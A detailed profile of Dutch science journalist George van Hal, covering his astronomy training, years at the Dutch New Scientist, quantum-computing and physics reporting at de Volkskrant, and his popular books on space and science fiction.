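# George van Hal, Dutch science journalist at New Scientist and de Volkskrant

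## From astronomy in Leiden to the Dutch New Scientist

George van Hal is a Dutch science journalist with a degree in astronomy. He writes mainly about physics and space, and has published popular books on those subjects and on science fiction. He works as a science editor at *de Volkskrant*, a Dutch national daily newspaper, where the title means a staff journalist on the science desk rather than its head.

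The profile *George van Hal* on Journa, a site that collects journalists' articles, lists his job at *de Volkskrant* as current. In March 2026 the newspaper published his *Kosmische vuurbol gezien boven Nederland, ingeslagen in Duitsland* (2026), about a fireball over the Netherlands. Before joining the newspaper, he spent thirteen years at a popular-science monthly, first as an intern, then as a freelancer and from 2010 as an editor. The monthly, called *New Scientist* since May 2013, is a Dutch-language magazine with its own editors, separate from the British weekly of the same name.

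### Astronomy, and a way out of research

Van Hal described his route into journalism in *Losgeslagen zwarte gaten* ("Runaway black holes", 2020), an interview by Marijn van Nijhuis for NVOX, a Dutch magazine for science teachers. Van Nijhuis interviewed him together with Ans Hekkenberg, another journalist with a background in astronomy. Van Hal and Hekkenberg had just written a book about strange objects in space, and some of the printed answers come from both of them.

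Unlike Hekkenberg, who named a physics teacher who had changed her plans, Van Hal named no one. His curiosity came from outside school, through science-fiction series on television and the books of Carl Sagan, the American astronomer famous for explaining the universe to the general public. He wished quantum mechanics had been taught at school then, because he would have decided much sooner that he wanted to learn about it.

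He went on to study astronomy in Leiden and took longer over the degree than he might have. When van Nijhuis asked what he would never do again, he mentioned the slow degree but said he would do it the same way, because the extra time left room for enjoyable things on the side. He did not say what those things were, so they may or may not have included magazine work. He said that watching football set him apart from his fellow students more than liking science fiction, which was common among them.

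Both interviewees remembered a student culture that expected graduates to do research and did not much accept students who looked at careers outside science. By 2020 they thought this had improved. Hekkenberg would have liked doing research, and choosing journalism ruled it out for good, but she found writing ten times as much fun. Van Hal disagreed with the saying that if you are too bad at research to do it yourself, you can always write about it. He thought writing was just as hard as doing good research, in a completely different way.

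That could be mere professional pride, but they jointly gave specific reasons why their training was useful. Physics, they said, teaches you to accept a theory you could never have thought up yourself, and it takes away the fear of formulas and research reports. A newspaper or magazine article covers only the surface of a complicated field. The writer has to understand that field well enough to know what can be left out without making the story incorrect.

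### Thirteen years at one magazine

Hekkenberg began as an intern at *New Scientist*, and van Hal told van Nijhuis that he had started in much the same way, when the magazine had a different name. For *New Scientist*'s *Dossier 100* (2022), a group of articles marking the hundredth issue, five former staff members each supplied a short CV and a message. Van Hal's CV lists him as an intern from 2005 to 2006, a freelancer from 2006 to 2010, and a "(coordinating) editor" from 2010 to 2018. The brackets presumably mean that he took on the coordinating role partway through that last period.

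It is less clear what the magazine was called in 2005. The anniversary issue lists four predecessors, *Natuur & Techniek* ("Nature & Technology"), *Natuurwetenschap en Techniek* ("Natural Science and Technology"), *NWT* and *NWT Magazine*, but gives no years for them. It was called *NWT Magazine* at the end of 2012, when its editor-in-chief, Irene de Bel, was asked whether her team wanted to make a Dutch-language *New Scientist*. They decided to combine copy from the British magazine with their own articles, mostly on Dutch and Belgian research, and the best regular features of *NWT Magazine*. The first issue came out on 23 May 2013. Van Hal had by then been with the magazine for eight years, three of them as an editor, and he stayed on when it became *New Scientist*.

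He was also copy editor (*eindredacteur*, the person who gives articles their last edit before print) of the *Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Natuurkunde*, a Dutch physics journal, and worked for some university papers. He did not tell van Nijhuis when he did this work or name the papers. His freelance years between 2006 and 2010 seem the most likely time for both, but that is an inference from his CV.

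"It is a small world," he added. Hekkenberg had done her internship under his supervision, and after several other jobs she returned to the editorial team when he left for *de Volkskrant*. In June 2022 he wrote that the news of his departure had appeared 42 issues earlier, in issue 58. The magazine appears eleven times a year, so he left around September 2018.

### The quantum computer and the perfect weather forecast

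The rule that a story must still be correct after all the leaving-out is hard to follow, as an interview from October 2015 shows why. For *Niet een beetje sneller, maar heel veel sneller* ("Not a bit faster, but a lot faster", 2015), Van Hal and Jim Jansen, who was the magazine's editorial chief by its hundredth issue, interviewed Leo Kouwenhoven. Kouwenhoven was a physicist at Delft University of Technology and the founder and director of QuTech, a laboratory that had opened in 2013 to build a quantum computer. The interview was timely because the Dutch government had promised QuTech 135 million euros over ten years in June, and the chipmaker Intel had joined Microsoft as a partner in September.

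An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Qubits can also become entangled, so that the value one of them takes depends on the value of another. A group of entangled qubits shares a single superposition of all the combinations of their values, and the computer calculates with that shared state. But qubits lose their information to their surroundings. The simplest way to correct errors in an ordinary computer is to copy a bit several times, repeat the calculation and go with the majority, but quantum mechanics forbids copying qubits this way. The Delft group planned instead to spread the information of one qubit over a circuit of many, some of which hold data while others are used only to check whether the qubits around them agree. An ordinary computer then uses the pattern of disagreements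 to work out which qubit has an error.

Kouwenhoven's answers mix large claims with caution. He said that what would happen once the quantum computer existed was easy to ask but impossible to answer, just as the inventor of the web protocol http could not have foreseen Facebook. He had the highest hopes for calculating materials, such as an electrical conductor without resistance or a material that does not break at very high temperatures. Laboratories now find such materials by trial and error. He said a calculation that now takes as long as the age of the universe would take a week, an answer that gave the piece its title. If energy could be stored without losses, he said, there would be no energy problem. He was more cautious about medicines, which he called a dangerous example because everyone would immediately conclude that the quantum computer was going to cure them. Within two answers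 he used the words "speculation", "fantasy" and "wishful thinking". He said it would take more than ten years in any case.

Van Hal and Jansen pressed him on dates. In November 2013 the magazine had reported that he aimed to have a quantum computer scientifically finished by 2019, and they asked if he was still on schedule. He said yes. A complete machine would cost several billion euros, so the realistic goal was a prototype beyond the "tipping point", meaning a circuit that runs quantum algorithms and corrects its own errors. In 2013 he had thought that seventeen qubits would be enough for one such circuit. Now he was aiming for fifty, and the laboratory had five in full working order. Six questions later, they asked whether he would have solved the problems of the fifty-qubit circuit by 2019. He replied that the original seventeen qubits would be there by then, but not the tipping point,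 so the schedule had slipped.

The introduction is much less careful. Van Hal and Jansen wrote, in their own voice, that the quantum computer would be here before long, with more raw computing power than all present computers put together. They wrote that nobody could predict what it would make possible, but two sentences later they predicted an accurate simulation of the earth's complete weather system, resulting in "hundred percent accurate" forecasts, and the design of new unbreakable materials. The unbreakable materials have a recognisable source in the interview, where Kouwenhoven talked, more modestly, about a material that survives heat. He does not mention the weather in any of his printed answers. In print that claim is Van Hal and Jansen's, although he may have mentioned it in the conversation and they may then have moved it to the introduction.

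In March 2018, while Van Hal was still on the staff, the magazine published Jean-Paul Keulen's *Ook een quantumcomputer voorspelt niet feilloos het weer* ("Even a quantum computer does not forecast the weather flawlessly"), an interview with Bas Edixhoven, a mathematician at Leiden University who thought that the scientists involved regularly raised false expectations. Keulen admitted at the start that *New Scientist* was certainly among the media that presented the quantum computer as an enormous step for humanity. Edixhoven cited weather forecasting as an application he did not find credible, and attributed the claim to the physicist Kouwenhoven by name. The printed article did not correct this, so Kouwenhoven was blamed for a sentence that Van Hal and Jansen had written.

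Edixhoven's objection was sound. He said the machine has to keep its data somewhere, and asked how many qubits all the information about the weather would require. IBM had a machine with a few dozen. Although a few dozen entangled qubits hold a very rich state, measuring a qubit always yields a plain 0 or 1, as the 2015 article explained, so fifty qubits give back only fifty ordinary bits. Edixhoven did not mention that faster calculation also cannot remove errors in the starting data. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow into large ones within days or weeks.

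He also objected more broadly to the idea that a quantum computer does everything faster. He said it was known to do much better only on a few specific problems. The standard examples are factoring large numbers, where the quantum method beats every published ordinary method, and simulating molecules and materials, which themselves obey quantum mechanics. The gain is much smaller for searching a long unsorted list, where a million entries take roughly a thousand steps. Kouwenhoven's hopes for materials and medicines rely on simulating molecules, so they are much more plausible than the weather example, though his timetable is a separate question.

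Edixhoven granted that a quantum computer could break the encryption in use at the time, which relies on multiplying large prime numbers. He expected other methods, running on ordinary computers, to withstand it, and thought switching to those would be far simpler than connecting everybody to a quantum network. His argument about investment is weaker. He compared the investments of Google and IBM with the millions that Shell puts into renewable energy out of a budget of billions, and said the companies would put everything into the quantum computer if it were really their highest priority. But companies rarely stake everything on one technology, even one that turns out to work. His advice about scientists who promise a result within so many years is more useful. He suggested writing the date in a diary and checking.

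For New Scientist's hundredth issue, Yannick Fritschy, an editor at the magazine, searched the first fifty issues for failed predictions. Fritschy called the quantum computer a subject the magazine had helped to hype, and found Kouwenhoven's old forecasts of a scientifically finished machine within six years and a scalable quantum internet by 2020. Fritschy judged that neither had quite come true, but that neither was easy to reject, since it is unclear when something is "scientifically finished". Other bold predictions were so rare that Fritschy concluded the magazine was nuanced. The search covered background articles but not interviews, such as the one with the hundred percent accurate weather forecast, and Fritschy wondered whether leaving them out had been a mistake.

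### The booklets

Van Hal also wrote a short book on the subject, *De quantumcomputer* ("The Quantum Computer"), subtitled "A digital revolution on the point of breaking out". It aims to give newcomers an accessible introduction to the "spooky" laws of nature that the machine calculates with. Veen Media released the e-book in its Pocket Science line on 2 October 2023 and the audiobook on 17 April 2024. The text is older, because Van Hal was already talking about the booklet in the NVOX interview of April 2020. The unabridged audiobook lasts 2.3 hours, or roughly 20,000 words at a normal reading pace.

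The publicity for Van Hal's *De quantumcomputer* makes claims similar to those in the 2015 introduction. According to the blurb at Hoeksteen Boekhandel, a Dutch bookshop, the quantum computer simulates the global climate "with ease", as well as the flow of blood through the body, and effortlessly cracks the best-encrypted information. The publisher's text for the library edition also mentions complete climate simulations, but only "with a bit of luck". A climate simulation is less ambitious than a perfect weather forecast because it calculates averages over many years, not the rain on a particular day, but Edixhoven's question about where all the data would go still applies. Blurbs are sales copy, however, so they are poor evidence of what Van Hal wrote in the book.

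*Elastisch universum* ("Elastic Universe") is a primer on the work of Erik Verlinde, a physicist at the University of Amsterdam. Its blurb describes Van Hal as an editor at *New Scientist* and a freelancer for the newspapers *NRC* and *de Volkskrant*, so the booklet predates his move to *de Volkskrant* in 2018, and he was evidently writing for the paper before he joined it. According to the blurb, Verlinde had been working on the theory for seven years. His first paper on it appeared in 2010, which suggests the booklet was published in about 2017.

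The theory tries to explain why stars in galaxies move as if far more mass were pulling on them than anyone can see, a mismatch astronomers have known about for decades. According to Quantum Universe's *Emergente zwaartekracht en het donkere heelal* ("Emergent gravity and the dark universe"), most researchers attribute the extra pull to dark matter, made of particles that nobody has identified yet, and there would have to be about five times as much of it as ordinary matter. Verlinde predicts that the experiments will not find such particles. In his account, gravity arises from something more basic, roughly as temperature arises from the motion of molecules, and the extra pull is a kind of elastic response to the presence of ordinary matter. This explains the title, and presumably also the blurb's question about what putty has to do with the true nature of the universe.

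The Dutch press covered the theory with much fanfare. Quantum Universe's *Het donkere heelal in het nieuws* ("The dark universe in the news") lists the headlines, including one in *de Volkskrant* that called dark matter a complete illusion. Keulen, who later interviewed Edixhoven, asked in the magazine *Kijk* whether this Dutchman was the new Einstein. Van Hal's article for *New Scientist* promised to explain why Verlinde's publication was so exciting. The booklet's publisher picked up both the comparison with Einstein and the word "revolutionary", though physicists had not agreed on either. The matter was still open in 2022, when Fritschy remarked that it would be quite something if a theory from 2016 had already been refuted altogether.

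A third booklet of this kind, van Hal's *Tossen met de kosmos* ("Tossing Coins with the Cosmos"), is about entropy, a measure of how many ways the parts of a system can be arranged without changing how it looks from outside. It starts with steam engines and ends with black holes and the search for a theory of everything.

When Van Nijhuis asked what he was proud of, Van Hal thought first of *De quantumcomputer*. A researcher gives copies to people who wonder what she does at work, which he said showed that he had managed to write accessibly about a complex subject. He was even prouder of his first book, *Robots, aliens en popcorn* ("Robots, Aliens and Popcorn"), because it combined his three hobbies.

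## Physics and space reporting at de Volkskrant

Van Hal moved to the science desk of *de Volkskrant* in the second half of 2018. When Van Nijhuis interviewed him, between an astronomy gala in December 2019 and the interview's publication in April 2020, he had been there for a year and a half. That puts his start between June and October 2018, which fits his departure from *New Scientist* around September. The oldest newspaper article in *George van Hal Amsterdam*, a short list on Journa, dates from 20 February 2019. The list is separate from his main profile, apparently because the site lists the place name in his byline as part of his name.

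Van Hal continued to cover much the same subjects at de Volkskrant. The organisers of Erasmuscon, a science-fiction convention held in Rotterdam in August 2024, introduced him as a science reporter covering astrophysics, physics and space for the newspaper. He was still writing for it in March 2026, when it published his article about the fireball.

By February 2026 Journa had listed 758 articles under Van Hal's name, including three in *de Volkskrant* on 24 January alone. Some are probably reprints, because his byline also appears in *Het Parool* and in the Belgian papers *De Morgen* and *HLN*, which have the same owner as *de Volkskrant*.

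### Google's quantum computer

About a year into the job, Van Hal returned to the subject of his interview with Kouwenhoven. In September 2019, a draft paper by Google researchers appeared on NASA's website and soon disappeared. The *Financial Times* had already seen it thanks to an automatic alert from Google's search engine for research papers, according to Computable, a Dutch computer industry publication. The researchers claimed "quantum supremacy", meaning that a quantum computer had done a calculation that no ordinary computer can do in a practical amount of time.

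On 27 September 2019, *de Volkskrant* published Van Hal's *Vijf vragen over quantumcomputer* ("Five questions about quantum computer"). The rest of the headline referred to a glimpse of a new computer era. The article covered a leaked draft of a Google paper. *Nature* published the final version on 23 October, almost four weeks later.

Google's Sycamore chip had 54 qubits, of which 53 worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2019), Google said the machine took 200 seconds to finish a task that would take the most powerful supercomputers 10,000 years.

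The task had no practical use. The researchers had the chip run a random sequence of operations and then measured all the qubits, which gave a string of 53 zeros and ones. They did this a million times. The strings are not equally likely, because the quantum states reinforce each other for some outcomes and cancel out for others. To produce a convincing list of strings, an ordinary computer has to work out those probabilities, and with 53 qubits there are about nine quadrillion possible strings. Each extra qubit doubles that number.

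This raises the awkward question, also posed in Computable, of how to prove something you can no longer check. Google's researchers ran simpler versions of the task, for which a supercomputer could still calculate the probabilities, and compared those probabilities with the chip's output. The chip made many errors, but they grew predictably as the circuits became larger. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how well the chip had done on the version that nobody could calculate.

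Google had shown that its chip was very fast at this one task, but its estimate that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years was too high. In October 2019, too late for Van Hal's article, IBM researchers calculated that a supercomputer could do the job in two and a half days if it stored the intermediate results on disk. IBM was also building quantum computers, so it had an interest in disputing Google's claim. But in 2022 a Chinese group produced a comparable list of strings in about fifteen hours on ordinary graphics processors.

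Computable quoted Ronald Hanson of QuTech, the Delft laboratory that Kouwenhoven had founded, as telling *de Volkskrant* after the result that a quantum computer able to do something useful, such as breaking encryption, was at least ten years away. Computable did not name the article or its writer, so either Van Hal or a colleague may have interviewed Hanson. Kouwenhoven had given much the same estimate four years earlier, in 2015.

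"A glimpse" is a fair description of what Google had achieved, and much more careful than the 2015 introduction, with its perfect weather forecasts. The phrase "new computer era" still implies that useful machines will come. A headline is limited evidence of a reporter's views, though, because at most newspapers an editor writes it.

In December 2024, Google's new Willow chip again beat the best supercomputer on a test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google's breakthrough Willow chip means we'll get useful quantum computers sooner*, presented this as a reason to expect useful machines earlier than some people had thought. More importantly, Willow's error correction improved as Google's researchers used more qubits for it. That was a step towards the "tipping point" Kouwenhoven had hoped to reach, but the researchers had shown this improvement only for storing information, not yet for running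 a useful calculation. Hanson's ten years end in September 2029.

### A prize for a Dutch physicist

On 6 April 2025, *de Volkskrant* published Van Hal's *Nederlandse natuurkundige krijgt prestigieuze prijs van 3 miljoen euro* (2025) ("Dutch physicist receives prestigious prize of 3 million euros"). The physicist must be Gerard 't Hooft of Utrecht University, who won a special Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics that weekend. The amount in the title is slightly too high. Utrecht University's *Gerard 't Hooft receives Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics* gives the prize as 3 million dollars, about 2.7 million euros at the time.

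A group of technology billionaires, including Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, set up the Breakthrough Prizes, which were first awarded in 2013. Earlier winners choose the new ones. 't Hooft had already shared the 1999 Nobel Prize with his former supervisor, Martinus Veltman.

According to the Breakthrough Prize's *Gerard 't Hooft*, the jury honoured him "for fundamental insights into gauge theory and the standard model". A newspaper reader would need almost every word of that explained. The standard model is the theory of all known elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. It is a gauge theory, which means that its forces follow from a symmetry. You can change certain quantities in the equations independently at every point in space and time without changing anything measurable, provided that there are also fields that carry forces.

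At the end of the 1960s, physicists had a promising theory of this kind for the weak force, which causes some forms of radioactivity. But when they tried to calculate anything precisely, they had to add up contributions from particles that exist only for an instant, and the sum came out infinite. In 1971 't Hooft, then still a doctoral student, showed that the infinities could be absorbed into a few quantities that experimenters measure anyway, such as masses and charges. The theory's other predictions are then finite, so experimenters can test them.

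*Gerard 't Hooft and 13,508 LHC physicists* (Merali, 2025) reports that another of that year's physics prizes went to the more than 13,500 people behind the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They had measured the mass of the Higgs particle more precisely and tested the standard model in many other ways. 't Hooft won his prize for making that theory usable. Dutch physicists work on the experiments too, but for a national newspaper, one Dutch winner is a more obvious headline than 13,508 winners from all over the world.

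Van Hal and Hekkenberg told van Nijhuis that a journalist has to understand a question at several levels, and that a writer must understand what lies underneath a story to know what can be left out. For example, a reporter writing a short news story about 't Hooft can leave out the infinities and still be correct in saying that he made it possible to calculate with the theory. Saying that he invented the standard model would be shorter and sound better, but it would be wrong, because other people had proposed most of it before him. A reporter who knows only the press release cannot tell which of these simplifications is harmless.

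Van Hal told van Nijhuis that he had his dream job and hoped to write the front page one day about the discovery of life on a distant planet. He and Hekkenberg also hoped for an answer to how quantum mechanics and gravity fit together, and for progress on dark matter and dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. They said they would cheer such breakthroughs because they could then write great stories about them. Van Hal has to check announcements of such discoveries especially carefully because he hopes they are true.

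### The cosmic cabinet of curiosities

Van Hal liked that books let him go much deeper into a subject than articles did. *Het kosmisch rariteitenkabinet* ("The Cosmic Cabinet of Curiosities"), the book that brought van Nijhuis to him and Hekkenberg, started in a pub. They thought it would be fun to collect the strangest things in space in one book. Hekkenberg was well placed to help because, according to Journa's *Ans Hekkenberg*, she regularly explains the news on radio and television.

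The book has thirty chapters. Van Hal and his co-author, Ans, told van Nijhuis that they had worried beforehand about finding enough cosmic oddities, but could have written sixty chapters. The limit helped them stop, and it made them think harder about the last fifteen subjects, so that the book would cover all kinds of oddities. They also had no trouble writing in one style, because each could have made the other's jokes.

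Van Hal had just finished a fairly serious book, close to academic physics, and wanted to see if he could turn research into something light and funny. He and Hekkenberg aimed the new book at readers from the age of twelve with at least a slight interest in the universe. But they hid a lot of physics in it, because you cannot explain why an object is strange without physics. They thought the theme of strange objects could cover all of physics, from relativity to thermodynamics, since these objects are the extreme cases and everything ordinary lies in between.

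Van Hal's favourite, for example, was KELT-9b, an extremely hot planet where, he said, the surface evaporates from under your feet, if you still had feet. Strictly speaking, KELT-9b has no surface, because it is a ball of gas almost three times as heavy as Jupiter, but hydrogen does escape from it into space. The planet circles its star in a day and a half, and its day side is over 4,000 degrees Celsius, hotter than many stars. The heat there also splits hydrogen molecules into loose atoms. Winds carry these to the cooler night side, where they pair up again and release the energy that it took to split them. To understand why the night side is so warm, you need to know from school chemistry that breaking a chemical bond takes energy and forming it gives the energy back.

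Hekkenberg preferred a black hole that races through the cosmos by itself. Such a black hole can form when two black holes merge and send out gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, often more strongly in one direction than in the other. The new black hole then recoils the other way, sometimes fast enough to leave its galaxy. In the interview she said we should keep our fingers crossed that none is on its way to Earth, and she saw possibilities for a science-fiction film. The danger is negligible because space is so empty.

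### Fraction of a pixel

In the spring of 2020, Van Hal did not expect to write another book for some years, but *Fractie van een pixel* ("Fraction of a Pixel"), subtitled "Stories with a cosmic perspective", came out in 2021. The 200-page book collects separate pieces about astronomy and space travel, which may explain why it came out so soon. Some of the pieces may have started as newspaper articles, though that is a guess.

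The title presumably refers to a photograph that the space probe Voyager 1 took in 1990 from about six billion kilometres away, in which the Earth fills about an eighth of a pixel. Carl Sagan, whose books had made Van Hal curious about space, had asked NASA for the picture and later wrote a famous passage about it. In Sagan's view, the picture showed how small human quarrels are and that we had better take care of the only home we have.

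The publisher, Nieuwezijds, quotes a description from NBD Biblion, which reviews books for Dutch libraries. The stories begin with missions to the moon, the sun and the planets, and continue with planets around other stars, black holes and the end of a universe that expands faster and faster. One subject is "glowing hot black ice", most likely superionic ice, a form of water that may exist deep inside Uranus and Neptune. Under enormous pressure, it stays solid at thousands of degrees because the oxygen atoms remain in a fixed lattice, while the hydrogen nuclei move freely between them. The moving nuclei conduct electricity, so this ice might help explain why the two planets' magnetic fields are so lopsided.

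The publisher, Nieuwezijds, quotes only favourable reviews, as one would expect. The reviewer for NEMO Kennislink, a Dutch popular-science website, praised the pace and the analogies. The reviewer for the Humanistisch Verbond, the Dutch humanist association, gave the book five stars and thought Van Hal explained complicated matters well. Two of the compliments come from publications he had worked for. The *Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Natuurkunde*, whose reviewer called the book excellent science journalism, had once employed him as copy editor, and he had worked at *New Scientist* for thirteen years. The reviewers largely agree that the book is easy to read. None of the quoted lines addresses whether the explanations are correct, which is the harder test by Van Hal's own standard.

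By 2024, the organisers of Erasmuscon credited him with seven popular-science books. That count matches the following titles: *Robots, aliens en popcorn*, the three booklets (on Verlinde's theory, the quantum computer and entropy), the two space books, and *Van lightsaber tot tijdmachine* ("From Lightsaber to Time Machine"), about science-fiction technology.

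## Science fiction, robots and artificial intelligence in Van Hal's books and columns

Two of Van Hal's seven books are about science fiction. *Robots, aliens en popcorn* came out in 2015, while he worked at *New Scientist*, and *Van lightsaber tot tijdmachine* in 2023, after he had moved to *de Volkskrant*. He was already interested in the subject at secondary school, where he and a friend gave a talk on the technology behind *Star Trek*.

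Van Hal told van Nijhuis that if he could have written only one book in his life, it would have been *Robots, aliens en popcorn*. He did not name the three hobbies that came together in it, but judging by the title, they may well be technology, space and cinema.

### Who inspires whom

The 2015 book covers major science fiction themes such as robots, journeys to distant stars and time travel. Computable's reviewer also found wormholes, fusion engines, self-replicating molecules and parallel universes in its 320 pages, along with a list of scientists who advise film-makers. Van Hal mainly argues that researchers and film-makers constantly borrow from each other. He asked whether Neil Armstrong would have walked on the moon without Jules Verne's stories and early films such as *Destination Moon*. He also asked whether the television news would have covered the world cup of robot football if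 writers like Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov had not first made everyone familiar with robots.

These questions have no firm answer, because nobody can rerun history without Verne. Individual careers are better evidence. Hermann Oberth, one of the founders of rocketry, said that Verne's novels had inspired him as a boy. He later influenced science fiction himself by advising the director Fritz Lang on a film about a flight to the moon.

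Van Hal's example of the iPad is weaker. He said that people were already reading the newspaper on a tablet in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and that this "newspad" inspired Apple's iPad. In the film, the astronauts watch a television interview on their tablets. The newspaper reading comes from the novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick. The tablets look remarkably like iPads, but Steve Jobs told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he started on a tablet because a Microsoft engineer kept boasting about one with a stylus.

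Van Hal's better examples included Suveen Mathaudhu, a materials researcher and comics fan who was trying to recreate Captain America's shield for the American army, and a physicist who had worked out in a scientific paper how a starship from *Star Trek* might fly faster than light. The physicist is probably Miguel Alcubierre, whose 1994 paper has "warp drive" in its title. Nothing can travel through space faster than light, but general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, does not limit how fast space itself can stretch. In Alcubierre's solution, space shrinks in front of the ship and expands behind it, carrying the ship along in a bubble in between. The bubble requires negative energy, in amounts that nobody knows how to produce.

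In *George van Hal over Back to the Future*, a radio interview for the Dutch public broadcaster VPRO from about the time of the book, Emmie Kollau talked with him about whether science fiction influences technology or the other way around. The car maker Lexus was then developing a hoverboard like the one Michael J. Fox rides in *Back to the Future Part II*, a 1989 film set partly in 2015. Superconductors in the board, cooled with liquid nitrogen, held it above a track with magnets underneath, so it did not work on ordinary pavement. The film clearly influenced Lexus, since a car maker has no other obvious reason to build a hoverboard.

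Computable's reviewer found the book very easy to read and thought it showed convincingly that film and science influence each other. The reviewer mainly complained that a book about films had no pictures and hardly any analysis of how the films look, and also noted that Van Hal did not go deeply into computing, which came up mostly in connection with robots and AI.

### A year of wanting things

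The second book, *Van lightsaber tot tijdmachine*, moves from the large themes to gadgets. Van Hal had written a regular column in *de Volkskrant* for a year about inventions from science fiction, called "Doe mij er ook zo een!" ("I'll have one of those too!"), and in the preface he calls it the book's main source. He updated and extended the material and added nine interviews with scientists, scientific advisers and novelists, including Mathaudhu, the man with the shield. Unlike the first book, this one has illustrations, by Geert Gratama.

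The book has 68 chapters, one for each technology. Twenty are about handy inventions, such as the invisibility cloak from *Harry Potter* and the suit from *Dune* that recycles the wearer's body moisture. Eleven are about space travel, nine about weapons and seven about robots and AI. Each chapter is usually about two pages long and has the headings "What?", "Where seen?" and "How close are we?" The first two sections take a few lines, and the third fills most of the chapter.

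The form suits a newspaper column because readers can start anywhere and always know what they will get. It also means the writer has to address whether the machine he describes exists. But "How close are we?" is ambiguous, since it could refer to a working model, a product on sale or a product people want. For most of the inventions, Van Hal answers that somebody is already developing the technology or that it is already available, which leaves open whether it will ever matter.

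Van Hal opens his chapter on *Star Trek*'s universal translator with the problem that people speak around 6,500 languages. He imagines no longer having to struggle with his fading school French at a French campsite. Earphones that translate French speech within seconds are now ordinary consumer products, although they still make mistakes and lag behind the speaker.

### Waving at a computer

The first chapter is about controlling a computer by moving your hands in the air. In Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), a policeman played by Tom Cruise stands at a transparent screen and sweeps images around without touching it.

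Spielberg wanted the technology to look slick and believable, so he approached John Underkoffler, a user interface expert at the MIT Media Lab. Underkoffler based the film's computer on technology he was already developing in the lab, so the film did not predict gesture control. In a widely watched 2010 TED talk, he operated his own computer in the same way as Cruise.

Van Hal cites a review in which researchers counted how often specialist papers on user interfaces referred to science fiction, and found that references to the film *Minority Report* had risen rapidly. This is good evidence that the film became a shared example, but weaker evidence that it changed what researchers built, because a writer can mention a famous scene when introducing work that was already under way.

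Gesture control still failed to catch on, despite several attempts. In 2015 Underkoffler told *The Guardian* that it was like having a mouse without an operating system that makes use of what the mouse can do. The mouse became useful once programmers had designed windows, icons and menus around it, and nobody had done the same for hand gestures. Van Hal also mentions critics of the film who objected that holding both arms up in front of a screen is bad ergonomics.

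Van Hal then suggested that the coronavirus might give the technology a second chance. A British company, Ultraleap, was promoting its touchless controls for lifts, information kiosks and medical equipment as "the cleanest interface ever". Van Hal attributed this claim to the company's website and hedged with "perhaps" and "possibly". He added that people could operate the latest phones from Samsung, Google and LG without touching the screen.

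That last remark was out of date when the book came out. Google had dropped its radar sensor for hand gestures from its new phone in 2020, and LG stopped making phones in 2021. The sentence probably comes from the newspaper column, which would date that instalment to 2020 or early 2021. Van Hal seems to have missed it when he updated the text.

Hand gestures have not made much of a comeback in lifts and kiosks either. The coronavirus turned out to spread mainly through the air, so buttons were less dangerous than people had feared. Hand gestures did find a place in headsets. Apple's Vision Pro, on sale since February 2024, tracks where wearers are looking and registers a small pinch of the fingers, so they can keep their hands in their lap. Apple also designed the operating system around these movements, which Underkoffler had said was missing. But headsets are still a niche product, and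 people at ordinary computers use a keyboard and mouse.

### Practising for the future

Van Hal begins the preface with the pleasure of dreaming about starships and lightsabers. He grants that science fiction is entertainment like any other fiction, then gives three reasons why he thinks it is more than that.

The first is that science fiction often shows a distorted version of the present, which lets people look at social problems without the preconceptions of daily life. Van Hal mentions *Star Trek* episodes that project human racism, sexism and love of war onto aliens. A famous one from 1969 has two enemies whose faces are black on one side and white on the other. They look the same to the human crew until one of them explains that his people are black on the right side and the other's are black on the left. Viewers have no stake in that quarrel, so they see at once how absurd it is, though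 they may not recognise their own quarrels in it.

Other stories are meant to speculate about the future, and they let people think about a technology before it arrives. For example, readers can consider what we would do if we could extend our lifespans or upload our minds to the cloud after death. This seems the strongest of his reasons, because a story can raise a good question even if its forecast is wrong.

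Van Hal also argues that stories can train the mind, so that people adapt faster when society changes. He cites a 2021 study that found that people who watched a lot of horror and pandemic films coped better psychologically with the coronavirus pandemic. They felt less stress, presumably because they already knew from the films how a pandemic disrupts daily life. The study must be *Pandemic practice* by Coltan Scrivner and colleagues, who questioned about three hundred Americans in spring 2020.

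Van Hal adds that there was "quite a bit" to be said against the study, without explaining what, but he still finds an effect of the films plausible. The obvious objection is that participants chose which films they watched. People who enjoy zombie films may be harder to upset in the first place, and would then have been calmer in 2020 even without the films. Scrivner and colleagues corrected for some differences in personality, but such corrections only cover what researchers have measured. The participants also reported their own stress. The study therefore fits Van Hal's idea but cannot show that the films made people calmer.

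Van Hal is less careful about predictions. He writes that science fiction's predictions come true with some regularity, and gives the moon landing, the mobile phone and the tablet as examples. But writers have imagined so many machines that it would be strange if none had been built. Judging how well science fiction predicts would require counting the misses too. That count could start with Van Hal's own 68 chapters, which include the hammer from *Thor* and a radio that sends messages to the past.

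Van Hal offers better support for the idea that scientists take inspiration from science fiction. While working on the column and the book, he kept finding explicit references to it in specialist papers, university press releases and interviews, and the researchers, advisers and authors he spoke to confirmed that it happens. However, press officers have a reason to mention lightsabers even if *Star Wars* didn't inspire the research, because the comparison gets the laboratory into the newspaper.

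### Robots, weapons and the Singularity

In *Robots, aliens en popcorn*, Van Hal discussed several types of film robot: cyborgs, androids, war robots and robots that care for people at home. He also touched on the British mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think. Turing found that question too vague and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Machines have become good at passing for human in this game since Van Hal wrote the book. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk to a person and an AI model side by side for five minutes. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

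Van Hal also asked whether robots are dangerous. Many novels and films suggest that they will be, and Computable's reviewer linked this fear to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By this reasoning, evil robots will follow if computers keep getting more powerful. Van Hal answered that robots are basically still computers and that people program them.

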